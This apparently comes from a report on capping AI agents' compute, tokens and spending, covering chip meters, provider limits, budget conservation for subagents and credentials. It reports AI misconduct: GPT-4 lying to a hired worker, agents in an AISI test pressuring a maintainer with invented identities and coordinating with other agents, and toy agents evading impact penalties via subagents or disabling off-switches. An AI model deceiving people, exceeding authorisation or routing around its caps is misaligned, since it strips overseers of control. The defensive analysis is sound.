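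Compute rules so far haven't depended on such hardware. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order required developers to report large training runs until the government revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that both relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check.

### Tampering, older chips and keys

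How much protection a chip needs depends on who might attack it. The laboratory agent can't open a chip unless someone puts it within reach of the robot arm, so a meter that software can't change may be enough. A government that wants to break a treaty has the chips, engineers and time. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether such a government could defeat the best enclosures, but a year later Petrie and Aarne thought it probably could.

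IBM already sells tamper-responsive enclosures for chips that handle secret keys. Some designs contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that even 2 centimetres of solid copper would leave a 700-watt chip 42°C hotter than the outside.

Defenders of these mechanisms reply that a treaty can work with imperfect enclosures. An operator who wanted to run 10^20 FLOP/s without a meter would have to break into 10,000 B200s without ruining them or alerting inspectors. Ansari therefore recommends making tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of making it impossible. But the operator would have to open only 139 enclosures if each one held a rack of 72 chips.

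Older chips don't have these mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues in reply that the unregulated share would shrink as new chips spread, if every new AI chip had the mechanism. Updating the firmware of existing chips would be faster but less secure, because an attacker can sometimes make a chip accept an invalid signature by disturbing its voltage at the right instant. Consumer graphics cards may be another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) excludes them from its review of ways to enforce AI treaties and leaves open whether they could be used to break such a treaty.

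Developers could also get around a fixed limit by training several specialised networks at separate sites and later directing each question to the most suitable one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes chips that halt at such a limit, lists this as a remaining risk. The networks exchange little data during training, so the chips could not easily detect that the networks belong to one system. Petrie and colleagues reply that smaller networks perform worse, and that regulators could lower the limits to allow for splitting and look for many similar runs at the same time. This would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

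Even if the hardware works perfectly, someone has to decide who signs the licences. Aguirre expects the company that sells the chips to sign them by default, which would let one company stop its customers' computers. The alternative is to require several signatures, such as three from a set of five keys. A thief with two keys then can't issue a licence, and losing two keys doesn't stop anyone's chips. But any three key holders can stop all the chips by refusing to sign.

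Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always be allowed to return to a minimal set of rules, such as the limit on cluster size, so that key holders could not impose arbitrary restrictions. Petrie and Aarne identify a serious drawback, which is that nobody could repair a security flaw in those permanent rules without the users' cooperation. Licence length also involves a compromise, because an operator with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months, while daily renewals would be a nuisance.

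In the simpler case of the laboratory, if the director holds the only key that can authorize more than 500 GPU-hours, the agent can't raise its own limit, but it can still write the director a convincing request for 5,000.

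## Setting spending and token limits for language-model agents

The laboratory probably can't put a meter in the chip that runs its agent's language model, because the chip belongs to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It can use the provider's limits and add its own in the agent's software and the payment system. As of late 2026, many of these limits take effect only after a delay, and some don't stop anything.

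### Token and step limits

The smallest thing anyone can limit is a single call, in which the agent's software sends text to the model and the model writes a reply. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that, with Anthropic's models, the provider cuts off a reply when it reaches the length set by max_tokens. This hard cap doesn't cover the text that the software sends or the number of calls, so an agent limited to 4,000 tokens per reply can still write 4 million tokens in 1,000 calls.

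OpenAI says its per-call limits count reasoning as well as visible output, so Khan's warning that output limits may not cover hidden reasoning doesn't apply to every provider. But if such a limit is low, the model may use it all up on reasoning and never reach the answer. Anthropic recommends allowing at least 64,000 tokens per call for its most thorough settings.

Step limits like the one in PocketFlow are standard. Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Amazon Bedrock, and found that all of them had step limits and time limits. Seven also fully supported token limits. The framework checks the step count before it starts another step, so the agent can't exceed the limit unless it can restart the program with a fresh count. But one step may use 500 tokens and the next 50,000, so a step limit is only a rough guide to cost. Ye and Tan found no built-in cost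 budgets in any of the eight frameworks.

### Spending limits on accounts

OpenAI lets customers set a dollar limit that resets each month, either for a whole organisation or for one project within it. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that the limit blocks requests only if the customer also switches on hard enforcement. Requests then fail once recorded spending reaches the limit. Spending can still go slightly over, because OpenAI keeps processing requests for a short time while the update reaches all its systems.

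The meaning of OpenAI's project limits has changed since the company introduced them in May 2024. Willison (2024) quoted the settings page at the time as saying that any request above the limit would be rejected. A later discussion on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of the monthly budget as a "soft" threshold above which requests continue as normal. A customer who set a limit in 2024 and never reread the page could have believed they had a cap when they had only an alert. The laboratory can check by setting a $1 limit on a test project and seeing whether requests above it fail.

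Google has similar caps for its Gemini models. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes before a cap takes effect, and the customer pays for anything spent in that time. Google Cloud suggests setting the cap slightly below the real limit. How far below depends on how fast the agent can spend. If the provider accepts at most 2 million tokens a minute at $15 per million, ten minutes of delay can cost $300.

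Some limits apply to a single product. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly cap on its Claude Tag service's work in an organisation's Slack channels. For the laboratory, a limit on each project is the most useful. If the agent has its own project, the provider's meter shows only the agent's use, and reaching the cap doesn't cut off the staff.

### Payment authorisations

Provider limits cover the model's bill but not the agent's purchases. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol for such purchases in 2025. The user signs a digital "mandate" that describes what the agent may buy and can include a maximum price. The signature makes it hard for the agent to change this limit unnoticed. The signature doesn't block payments, so the limit is enforced only if a merchant, card network or bank checks the mandate and refuses purchases that exceed it.

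Visa and Mastercard announced similar schemes in the same year. They give the agent a substitute card number that the card network can restrict and tie to that agent. A programmable wallet can check the limit during the payment itself. A smart contract holds the money, and its code rejects any transfer above the limit, so there is no later bill to dispute.

Spending limits for agents need to cap the total as well as each purchase. An agent permitted to spend up to $900 on an order can spend $9,000 in ten orders. A laboratory using such an agent would want its own gateway to add up the month's payments.

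| Limit | Who enforces it | When | Hard cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per call | Model provider | While the model writes | Yes, for one reply |
| Steps | Agent framework | Before each new step | Yes, for the number of steps |
| Monthly spending, enforced | Provider's billing system | After recorded spending reaches the limit | Nearly, with some overshoot |
| Monthly spending, alert only | Nobody | The provider sends a message | No |
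| Signed payment mandate | Merchant, card network or bank | Before payment | Only if one of them checks and refuses |
| Programmable wallet | The wallet's code | During the transfer | Yes, for money in that wallet |

### Agent Contracts

These limits sit in different places, and none of them defines the task that the money is for. Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts put the task and its limits into one document with seven parts. A contract for one of the laboratory's purchases might look like this:

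1. **Input (I):** a request for 200 boxes of gloves.
2. **Output (O):** an order confirmation in a set format.
3. **Skills (S):** the tools that the agent may use, here a supplier search and an order form.
4. **Resources (R):** 300,000 tokens and $900.
5. **Time (T):** two hours from the start.
6. **Success criteria (Φ):** weighted conditions and a score that the agent has to reach.
7. **Termination conditions (Ψ):** events that end the contract, such as using up a budget, running out of time or a cancellation by the staff.

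The weights in the sixth part need care. If the right item counts for 0.5, delivery by Friday for 0.3 and a price below the last quote for 0.2, with a pass mark of 0.8, an order that meets the first two conditions passes even if the gloves cost more than the last quote. But a good score elsewhere can't make up for breaking the $900 limit.

Ye and Tan tested the idea on 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote code, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted every problem twice, with and without a contract:

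| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Mean tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut token use by 90%, but the experiment can't show that the token limit was responsible. The agents with a contract also had half as many rounds, prompts that mentioned the budget, and updates on how much of it remained. The published settings also list a maximum of six model calls. Any of these could have reduced token use.

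The 50,000-token limit probably had very little direct effect. Token use under the contract had a standard deviation of about 3,200, so the limit was more than 14 standard deviations above the mean, and few if any runs can have reached it. The number of calls fell by half, and the average number of tokens per call fell from about 3,800 to 770. The drop in tokens per call could be due to shorter replies or to stopping early, because each extra round usually makes the agent send a longer history. Measuring the effect of the limit itself would require an experiment with the same prompts and the same number of rounds in both groups.

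The agents solved 42 problems without a contract and 37 with one (p = 0.13). If contracts made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time. This doesn't show that quality was equal. Working back from the p-value, the data fit any effect of contracts from a gain of about 2 percentage points in success to a loss of about 16, which a laboratory would notice in its purchasing.

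Ye and Tan also tested a model on 50 logic puzzles in three settings. With no extended reasoning and a 30-second time limit, the model solved 70%. With moderate reasoning and 90 seconds, it solved 86%. But 26% of the attempts in the fast setting ran out of time, compared with 10% in the slow one. If every timeout counted as a failure, timeouts made up most of the fast setting's failures, and the model might have done about as well without extra reasoning if it had been allowed to finish.

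#### The $47,000 bill

Ye and Tan begin with a story, taken from a November 2025 article in Tech Startups, about a team whose agents ran up a $47,000 bill because two of them kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, reports that the story first appeared on Medium and that Tech Startups added details, including the roles of the four agents. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) traces it to GetOnStack, a company that used the story to promote its product for preventing such failures.

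The weekly costs in both accounts also don't add up to the reported bill. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658, and neither account explains the remaining $21,000. The failure is plausible, since a loop between two agents with no step limit will continue until someone stops it, but the only evidence for the size of the bill is a claim by a company with something to sell.

Jenkins, a chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that an agent he had left running used about $1,000 in a weekend. At that rate, roughly $21 an hour, even a spending cap with a ten-minute delay would have stopped the agent within a few dollars of the limit.

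### Telling a model its budget

Writing a budget into an agent's instructions is the simplest way to limit it, but the agent can still exceed the budget. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used 258 tokens to work through an arithmetic question step by step. It used 86 tokens when instructed to use fewer than 50, and 157 when instructed to use fewer than 10.

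A model told to stay within a very small token budget can use more tokens than it would with a larger one, an effect Han and colleagues call "token elasticity". They attribute it to the model exceeding a budget it can't meet and going back to reasoning at length. A laboratory that tried to make its agent cheaper by stating ever smaller budgets could therefore end up paying more. But when the model first estimated a reasonable budget for each question, token use fell by 67% on average, while accuracy fell by less than 3%.

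Agents can also use far less than their budget. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave agents hard questions to research on the web. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed up to 100 searches and 100 page visits, but it made about 14 searches and opened one or two pages. It answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. It often stopped because it had found an answer that seemed good enough or was stuck.

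Liu and colleagues then added a short message after every tool result, showing how much of the budget was left. With a budget of only 10 searches and 10 visits, the agent that received these messages answered 12.8% of questions correctly. It spent 6.8 cents per question, compared with 9.9 cents for the agent without messages on the larger budget. But at the same budget of 10, the agent with messages spent about 30% more than the agent without them, which spent 5.2 cents. The message also included an instruction to make the best use of resources, which the agent seems to have followed. Announcing a generous budget may be a mistake for anyone who wants an agent to do less. In all these tests, ordinary software ended the run when a budget ran out, so the limit held regardless of the model's behavior.

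Training can make a model follow a budget more closely. *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts markers into the text during reasoning and trains the model to respond to them. With two small models, this improved accuracy by an average of 4.9% across the budgets tested and kept the length closer to the target. *Star Elastic* (2026) instead assigns the long reasoning to a smaller version of a model and the final answer to a larger one, so each reasoning token takes less compute.

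The experiments on elasticity and unused budgets involved models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave better. Anthropic's documentation, which covers models released in 2026, still describes its "task budget" as "a soft hint, not a hard cap". The model sees a running countdown of the tokens left for a task so that it can finish properly instead of stopping halfway. It may exceed the budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing the action. Each new user message also starts a new budget, so a program that keeps sending "continue" can keep the agent running indefinitely.

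### Choosing a cap from task costs

The laboratory has to decide which tokens to count before it chooses a limit. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent makes three calls to check some code for security problems, and each call resends the whole conversation so far. The task budget counts only new material, which comes to 19,000 tokens. Counting everything sent and written gives about 35,800. The second figure is closer to what the laboratory pays for, although providers may charge less for text already processed. The laboratory's limit of 50 million tokens should specify that it counts tokens the second way, or the agent could use nearly twice as much as the staff intended.

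The next step is to measure what ordinary tasks use. Anthropic recommends running a representative sample without a budget and starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that 99% of tasks stay below. Liu and colleagues chose a limit in a similar way for some of their tests, allowing 50 uses of each tool because only 0.8% of the questions needed more.

Suppose the laboratory agent handles 1,000 purchases a month. Until the staff have their own data, they could borrow the figures from Ye and Tan's agents without a contract, which used 34,606 tokens on average with a standard deviation of about 73,000. Buying gloves isn't programming, so these numbers are placeholders. A standard deviation twice the mean suggests that most tasks are cheap and a few are very expensive. A lognormal distribution has this shape, and the one that matches both figures has a median of about 14,900 tokens. The share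 of tasks that need more than c tokens is then

1 − N((ln c − 9.61)/1.30)

where ln is the natural logarithm and N(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Prices vary by model and change often. Anhaia lists $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and the laboratory should replace these with its provider's current prices. If four-fifths of the tokens are input, the average is $5.40 per million:

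| Cap per task (tokens) | Legitimate tasks stopped, out of 1,000 | Cost of a task that reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 410 | $0.11 |
| 50,000 | 175 | $0.27 |
| 100,000 | 71 | $0.54 |
| 300,000 | 10 | $1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | Fewer than 1 | $5.40 |

Raising the cap from 100,000 to 300,000 tokens lets 61 more purchases go through each month and adds $1.08 to the cost of each runaway task. If finishing a stopped purchase by hand takes staff five minutes, the lower cap wastes about five hours of their time a month. On cost alone, 300,000 is clearly the better choice, and it is also close to the 99th percentile of about 306,000. But Anthropic's advice is for a budget that the model can exceed. An enforced cap at the same level stops one task in a hundred, so the laboratory might set it higher still.

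The monthly limit caps the agent's total use at 50 million tokens. A thousand average tasks use about 35 million, which leaves 15 million, enough for about 50 runaway tasks at 300,000 tokens each. Once the agent reaches the limit, it stops working for everybody until the first of the next month, even on urgent orders. At these prices the full 50 million tokens cost $270, or $750 if every token were output, so the laboratory could afford a larger reserve.

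The calculation treats every past task as legitimate, which may be wrong. The agents without a contract failed on 40% of the problems, and some of the largest totals may come from runs that were stuck in loops. If 2% of the laboratory's sample were loops and these had the largest totals, the 99th percentile would fall in the middle of them, and the cap would let half of them finish. Someone has to look at the runs with the largest totals before using them to set a limit.

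The agent's set-up matters just as much. For Ye and Tan's agents under contract, the same calculation gives a 99th percentile of about 16,000 tokens. A cap of 50,000 tokens would stop almost none of their tasks, compared with 175 in 1,000 for the agents without a contract. The laboratory should therefore measure token use again whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the number of rounds.

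### Cost control and safety

Providers built these limits to control bills. PPC Land reports that Google introduced its caps after developers had billing problems, and Willison welcomed OpenAI's 2024 version because he could put a demonstration online without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. OpenAI warns customers that a hard limit can interrupt their service. Businesses accept that drawback to keep their bills predictable, but someone worried about a misbehaving agent would want the limit to interrupt it.

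The limits add some safety by ending loops that nobody is watching and restricting what a thief can do with a stolen account password. An agent that started a large project of its own through the laboratory's account would also use tokens, and an alert at half the budget could lead someone to ask why so many had been used.

The monthly token cap is far too loose to prevent most harms. It allows 100,000 emails of 500 tokens each, and a single email could be enough to persuade the director to sign a bad contract. A cap low enough to prevent that email would also prevent the agent from ordering gloves.

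A sudden stop can cause harm as well. The agent might order enzymes that must stay frozen, then reach its limit before asking anyone to receive the delivery. The laboratory could reserve some tokens for finishing a task, or have ordinary software notify the staff about every open order when the agent stops.

Who can change the settings matters more when a limit is meant for safety than when it is meant to control costs. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, anyone with an administrator's key can delete the organisation's hard limit with one request, so the agent's software should never hold that key. Even without it, the agent gets a new budget when the month ends. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that Google's caps also reset automatically and that the blocked service then resumes. This is convenient for a business that has only overspent, but if the laboratory's agent reached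 its limit on the 29th because it was doing something it shouldn't, it could carry on a few days later before anyone had investigated, unless the laboratory requires a person to restart it.

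## Closing the loopholes of subagents, delegation and hired people

A limit on the laboratory agent's own account does not by itself limit the other programs and people it recruits. Impact penalties have a similar gap. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can escape its penalty by building a subagent, a second agent that acts for it, and then doing nothing itself.

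### A helper outside the penalty

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid with two buttons has the task of getting any robot onto the blue button. The penalty is a simple form of attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary goal, to get a robot onto the red button. If the robot is d moves from the red button, its value for that goal is γ^d, where γ is the discount rate. The robot starts 8 moves from the red button, next to the parts for a second robot.

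With the stepwise inaction baseline, a robot that does nothing receives no penalty. Once its helper is running, the first robot can stand still forever without penalty, whatever the helper does. Only building the helper could trigger a penalty, and the robot avoids this by programming the helper to wait two turns before it moves. During those turns the helper can neither speed up nor block a walk to the red button, so the first robot's value for the auxiliary goal stays the same.

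The inaction baseline, which compares the world with one where the robot never acted, is harder to evade. Suppose it penalises only gains in ability. The robot must then stay at least 8 moves from the red button, so it needs a 28-move detour to reach the blue one. A helper can take the direct route past the red button in 9 moves. The helper's route adds no penalty, because the penalty depends on how quickly the first robot could get the red button pressed, and that robot is still 8 moves away. Building the helper is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 moves.

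This works only if the first robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the first robot could send it onto the red button from the next square, which would raise the first robot's value from γ^8 to γ. The helper also can't press the red button without causing a penalty, so it escapes the limit on what a robot could do but is still bound by a weaker limit on what actually happens.

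Armstrong reaches these results for the three penalties:

| Penalty | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does that neutralise the penalty, with the inaction baseline? | With the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

Twenty billion questions with the inaction baseline still works when an agent uses a subagent, because it compares facts about the world regardless of which robot changed them. Relative reachability is meant to stop an agent from losing options, and a subagent doesn't help the agent lose more of them without being penalised. Attainable utility preservation is also meant to stop an agent from gaining power, and a subagent undermines that protection. "Probably" and "mostly" are there because there is no general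 proof. Armstrong found ways round the penalty in small examples and argues that a very capable agent would find them in larger ones, even though using many auxiliary goals would restrict the agent more than using one.

The underlying problem can arise with only one robot. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so an agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight past the red button without a penalty.

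Turner responded the same month with a version whose only auxiliary goal is the agent's real task. The helper trick relies on the agent's measured ability staying flat while the task gets done, which is much harder when that ability is measured on the task itself. In one small grid world, an agent using this version disabled its off-switch only when the penalty's weight was 0.125 or less, while an agent using the earlier version did so at weights up to 1. Critics objected that he had barely tested the new version and that it no longer discourages damage unrelated to the task, such as breaking a vase.

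Armstrong also found a way round the new version. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if it finishes building the helper on schedule, but not if it finishes a turn late. Carrying on and pausing then both delay the agent by one turn, so neither looks like a gain in ability and building the helper brings no penalty. Turner listed this among the remaining problems. It had survived several redesigns, which he took as some evidence that it was harder than the others, but he still expected a better design to solve it.

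### What carries over to caps

Most of this doesn't work against a spending cap, because the payment gateway doesn't use a baseline or an estimate of what the agent could do. An agent that builds a subagent and goes idle still has only the money left on the ledger, and it can't get more by restricting itself.

Like the penalty, a cap applies to one agent. A cap on an account limits what passes through that account, so a subagent that uses a different account is outside the cap, just as the second robot was outside the penalty. Caps are weaker than the penalty in one respect, because Armstrong's robot had to give up control of its helper. The laboratory agent could direct a program on a free outside server step by step, and none of this would appear in the ledger.

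### The conservation rule

For subagents that use the laboratory's gateway, a simple remedy is a conservation rule, under which the budgets an agent gives its subagents never add up to more than its own. Ye and Tan write this as Σ b_i ≤ B for every resource, where B is the parent's budget and b_i is subagent i's share.

Suppose the laboratory agent has a $10,000 budget. It grants $6,000 to a subagent that buys equipment, then tries to grant $5,000 to one that buys consumables. The gateway refuses the second grant because the two would total $11,000. The agent could grant $4,000 instead, but would then have nothing left to spend itself. If the gateway deducts every grant from the giver's balance, the limit holds for any number of levels of delegation. The equipment subagent can divide its $6,000 among helpers, and the total that the agent, subagents and helpers have spent or still hold will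 not exceed $10,000.

Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget for surprises and dividing the rest among subagents equally, by the estimated difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. Any budget a subagent doesn't use returns to a common pool.

They tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, one agent searched for information, a second analysed it and a third wrote a report, with 100,000 tokens to share between them. The allocations never exceeded the parent's budget, as expected, because the software checked each one before making it. This doesn't show that the agents stayed within their shares. The agent that had used 56,000 tokens when the monitor stopped it was part of this test, and its share was 40,000. A 15% reserve would not have covered the overrun of 16,000. If the other two agents had used everything they could have been given, the total would have reached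 116,000. So besides dividing the budget correctly, the system has to reserve the maximum each action could use before the action starts.

Report quality varied much less with contracts than without them, but most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract.

The conservation rule limits money and tokens but not the number of agents, so a thousand subagents with $10 each satisfy it. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) points out that each additional agent with authority to act is another chance of an irreversible mistake, and applies the conservation idea to the probability of harm. If the laboratory accepted a 1% chance of a serious mistake in total, ten subagents could have 0.1% each. The risk estimates must remain valid after the parent chooses which subagent to use. Otherwise, a parent that always picks the subagent with the lowest estimated risk will tend to pick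 ones whose estimates are too low.

### Credentials that holders can only narrow

A subagent also needs permission to act, usually a digital credential that it shows to the gateway. If the laboratory agent shares its own credential, every subagent gets all of the agent's rights. A better kind of credential lets the holder add restrictions before passing it on, but never remove any.

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, work this way. *AIP* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind paper from 2026 proposes credentials for AI agents built directly on them. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions in plain text and a signature. The signature comes from an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code from which nobody can work out the key. Each new restriction uses the previous signature as its key:

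1. The gateway computes s_0 = HMAC(secret, "laboratory orders") and gives s_0 to the agent.
2. The agent adds "at most $6,000", computes s_1 = HMAC(s_0, "at most $6,000") and passes on only s_1.
3. The subagent adds "gloves only" and computes s_2 = HMAC(s_1, "gloves only") for its own helper.

The helper can't delete "gloves only", because it would need s_1, which it can't recover from s_2. The gateway has the original secret, so it can recompute the chain from the listed restrictions and check that the signatures match. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), a managing agent uses this method to make a credential read-only before passing it to an agent that searches a database.

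But narrowing a credential doesn't divide the budget. The laboratory agent could use its $10,000 credential to make two narrower ones, each limited to $6,000, which together would permit $12,000 in spending. Zhu and Wang make the general point that two subagents can hold the same narrow right even though only one of them may use up what remains.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a delegated credential to cover the same action and resource as its parent, with no larger a budget, no later an expiry and fewer further delegations allowed. These conditions limit the budget of each delegated credential but not their total, so the laboratory also needs a shared ledger. Sikaroudi's software subtracts a subagent's allowance from its parent's, and a parent with a limit on some resource can't create a subagent without a limit on that resource. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment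 system for agents, each purchase by a subagent also reduces the parent's budget.

Zhu and Wang describe two further ways to overspend. When branches of the work rejoin, a subagent can count the same credit twice. If two subagents each tell a third about the same $1,000 of credit, the third must not count it as $2,000. Subagents that lose contact with the ledger can also spend the same money twice. If $400 remains and two disconnected subagents may each spend it, they can spend $800 in total. To prevent this, someone has to assign the $400 to one of them beforehand, and the other has to wait even if the first never uses the money.

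### The contractor's account

The conservation rule and the ledger cover only the laboratory's own accounts. Suppose the agent pays a contractor $500 for a survey of microscope suppliers, and the contractor does the work with an AI system on his own account, which has a limit of $20,000 a month. The agent has broken no rule, because it granted him no budget and the $500 is well within its own budget.

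His system processes 60 million tokens for the survey. At $5.40 per million, the average price in the earlier example, that costs him $324 and leaves him a profit. The agent's token meter records none of these tokens, although they exceed the agent's monthly limit.

The dollar cap limits this kind of outsourcing. A contractor who pays the same price for tokens loses money on a $500 job if he uses more than about 93 million of them. But the agent's whole $10,000 would buy 1.85 billion tokens, or 37 times its monthly limit, so the token cap restricts very little if the agent may pay outsiders. The dollar cap restricts less if the contractor has free credits or accepts a loss in the hope of later orders. His account could then supply up to 3.7 billion tokens for $500.

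Whether those 60 million tokens should count against the agent depends on how the specifier attributes resources.

If the laboratory counts **by account**, it includes only what passes through accounts it has linked to the agent, so the contractor's tokens don't count. A gateway can check this before every action, but it also has to control who opens accounts. *FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that limits how much data AI agents can extract. Tasks that descend from one approved request share a ledger, but two separately approved requests have two ledgers and so twice the capacity. Khan's compiler check has a similar gap, because any code that can call the function for creating budgets can create a new budget.

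The laboratory can count **by control**, including whatever is used by anyone who takes the agent's orders, much as financial regulators add together accounts under common control. The 60 million tokens count if the agent gives instructions directly to the contractor's AI system, but not if the contractor decides how to do the survey. This rule gives the agent a reason to give up control, as Armstrong's robot did. Control can also be hard to define. Armstrong points out that the robot's helper could be a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn.

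If the laboratory counts by purpose, it includes everything used to do the agent's work, which is all 60 million tokens. Someone then has to find out what each job was for. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tie each credential to a stated purpose, such as paying a bill, and the gateway accepts only purposes on an approved list. This stops an agent from reusing a credential for a different stated purpose. However, the AI model itself states the purpose, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't treat that statement as evidence that the action is harmless.

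The laboratory can count only the resources that nobody would have used without the agent. If a contractor processes 60 million tokens for the agent but would have processed 20 million of them anyway for another client, 40 million count. This method comes closest to measuring the agent's influence, and it also covers people who help for free. But it can leave resources uncounted when two laboratories' agents order the same survey. The contractor would have done the survey for either agent alone, so neither made a difference on its own and neither laboratory counts the 60 million tokens.

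| Attribution | Tokens charged to the agent | What someone has to know | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 0 | Which accounts belong to the agent | An account that nobody has linked to it |
| Control | 0 or 60 million | Who takes orders from whom | Giving up control |
| Purpose | 60 million | What each job was for | Stating another purpose |
| Difference made | 40 million | What would have happened otherwise | Work that someone might have done anyway |

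The laboratory can use only the first of these for a hard cap, because the gateway can't verify the others before it pays. The laboratory could still attribute by purpose afterwards. If contractors had to report the tokens they used, staff could subtract those tokens from the agent's allowance, but the laboratory could do little to check the reports.

### Hiring people

People can do things that the agent's own equipment can't. In a 2023 test by the Alignment Research Center, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model got a hired worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers helped the model with parts of the task, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4 could have arranged this alone.

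By 2026, services such as the website RentAHuman let AI agents search for workers and book them through a software connection. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found only 303 active listings on 20 February, when the homepage displayed a count of 12,049 "total bounties". The homepage figure probably counts every opening the site has ever advertised, since one listing can have several.

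*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. The platform labels some job-posting accounts as agents or bots. Among listings from those accounts, 75% called for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of listings from accounts labelled as human. The sample was not random, and it shows only what was requested, not what anyone did. Still, it suggests that agents, or people using them, look for help with things that software can't do.

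In the laboratory, this makes the limit on the robot arm much weaker than it looks. The arm can't leave the room, but the agent could pay someone $50 to carry a bottle of solvent across town. The gateway would record the $50, and the arm's sensors would record nothing. A dollar cap limits how much of this help the agent can buy, but a list of approved payees that leaves out such services would more reliably prevent the agent from buying any. The list still wouldn't stop a person from hiring helpers on the agent's behalf.

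### Persuading people

Persuading someone may use no resources except the tokens in a message. In its *Incident Report* of August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that agents in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press one of its maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

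The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and in several cases only human caution prevented a worse result.

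A spending cap would not have prevented the attempt, because the attempt didn't depend on paying the maintainer. AISI's remedies are tighter control of network access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

In the same incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. No agent had granted another a budget, so a conservation rule would not have covered this sharing.

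### Rules on creating agents and on communication

The laboratory can therefore close some channels with caps, but others need a rule about who may act or whom the agent may contact:

| Channel | What a cap can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents that use the gateway | Limit their total use, with a conservation rule | A limit on their number |
| Programs on outside computers | Limit only those that cost money | A rule on creating agents, and no network access except through the gateway |
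| Contractors with their own AI systems | Limit their fees | Approved payees and reports of what they used |
| People hired for physical tasks | Limit their fees | Approved payees and tasks |
| People who help for nothing | Limit the number of messages | A rule on communication |
| Messages and accounts left for other agents | Very little | A ban on public posts and on opening accounts |

A rule on creating agents can be quite exact. *L3M* treats creating agents as a separate permission with three levels. At the lowest, an agent can't create others. At the middle level, it can create only subagents that end when the call that started them ends. At the highest, its subagents can keep running. If an agent requests a subagent with wider rights than its own, the software refuses the whole request instead of reducing those rights. *AESP* goes further by requiring a person to sign for each subagent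 before it exists and preventing a parent agent from approving its subagent's requests. Either rule works only for agents created through the system that enforces it, so an agent that can upload a program to an outside server can bypass it.

Rules on communication are harder to write, because the laboratory agent has to contact suppliers to do its job. For messages between programs, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the principle that a message carries no authority. An agent that receives a request can act on it only with its own credentials, and the gateway can refuse a payment if the recipient's name comes only from untrusted text. With GPT-5.4, a recent model, no attack succeeded in either of two sets of tests, though they ran each test only once. The attacks planted misleading instructions in material that the agent read, which is a different problem from an agent trying to recruit others.

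The laboratory could apply the same principle to its staff. An email from the agent would never count as approval, and a technician who received one would still need the director's signature for any purchase outside the technician's own limit. This would prevent the agent from getting a larger purchase through by persuading a technician, but the agent could still persuade the director to sign.

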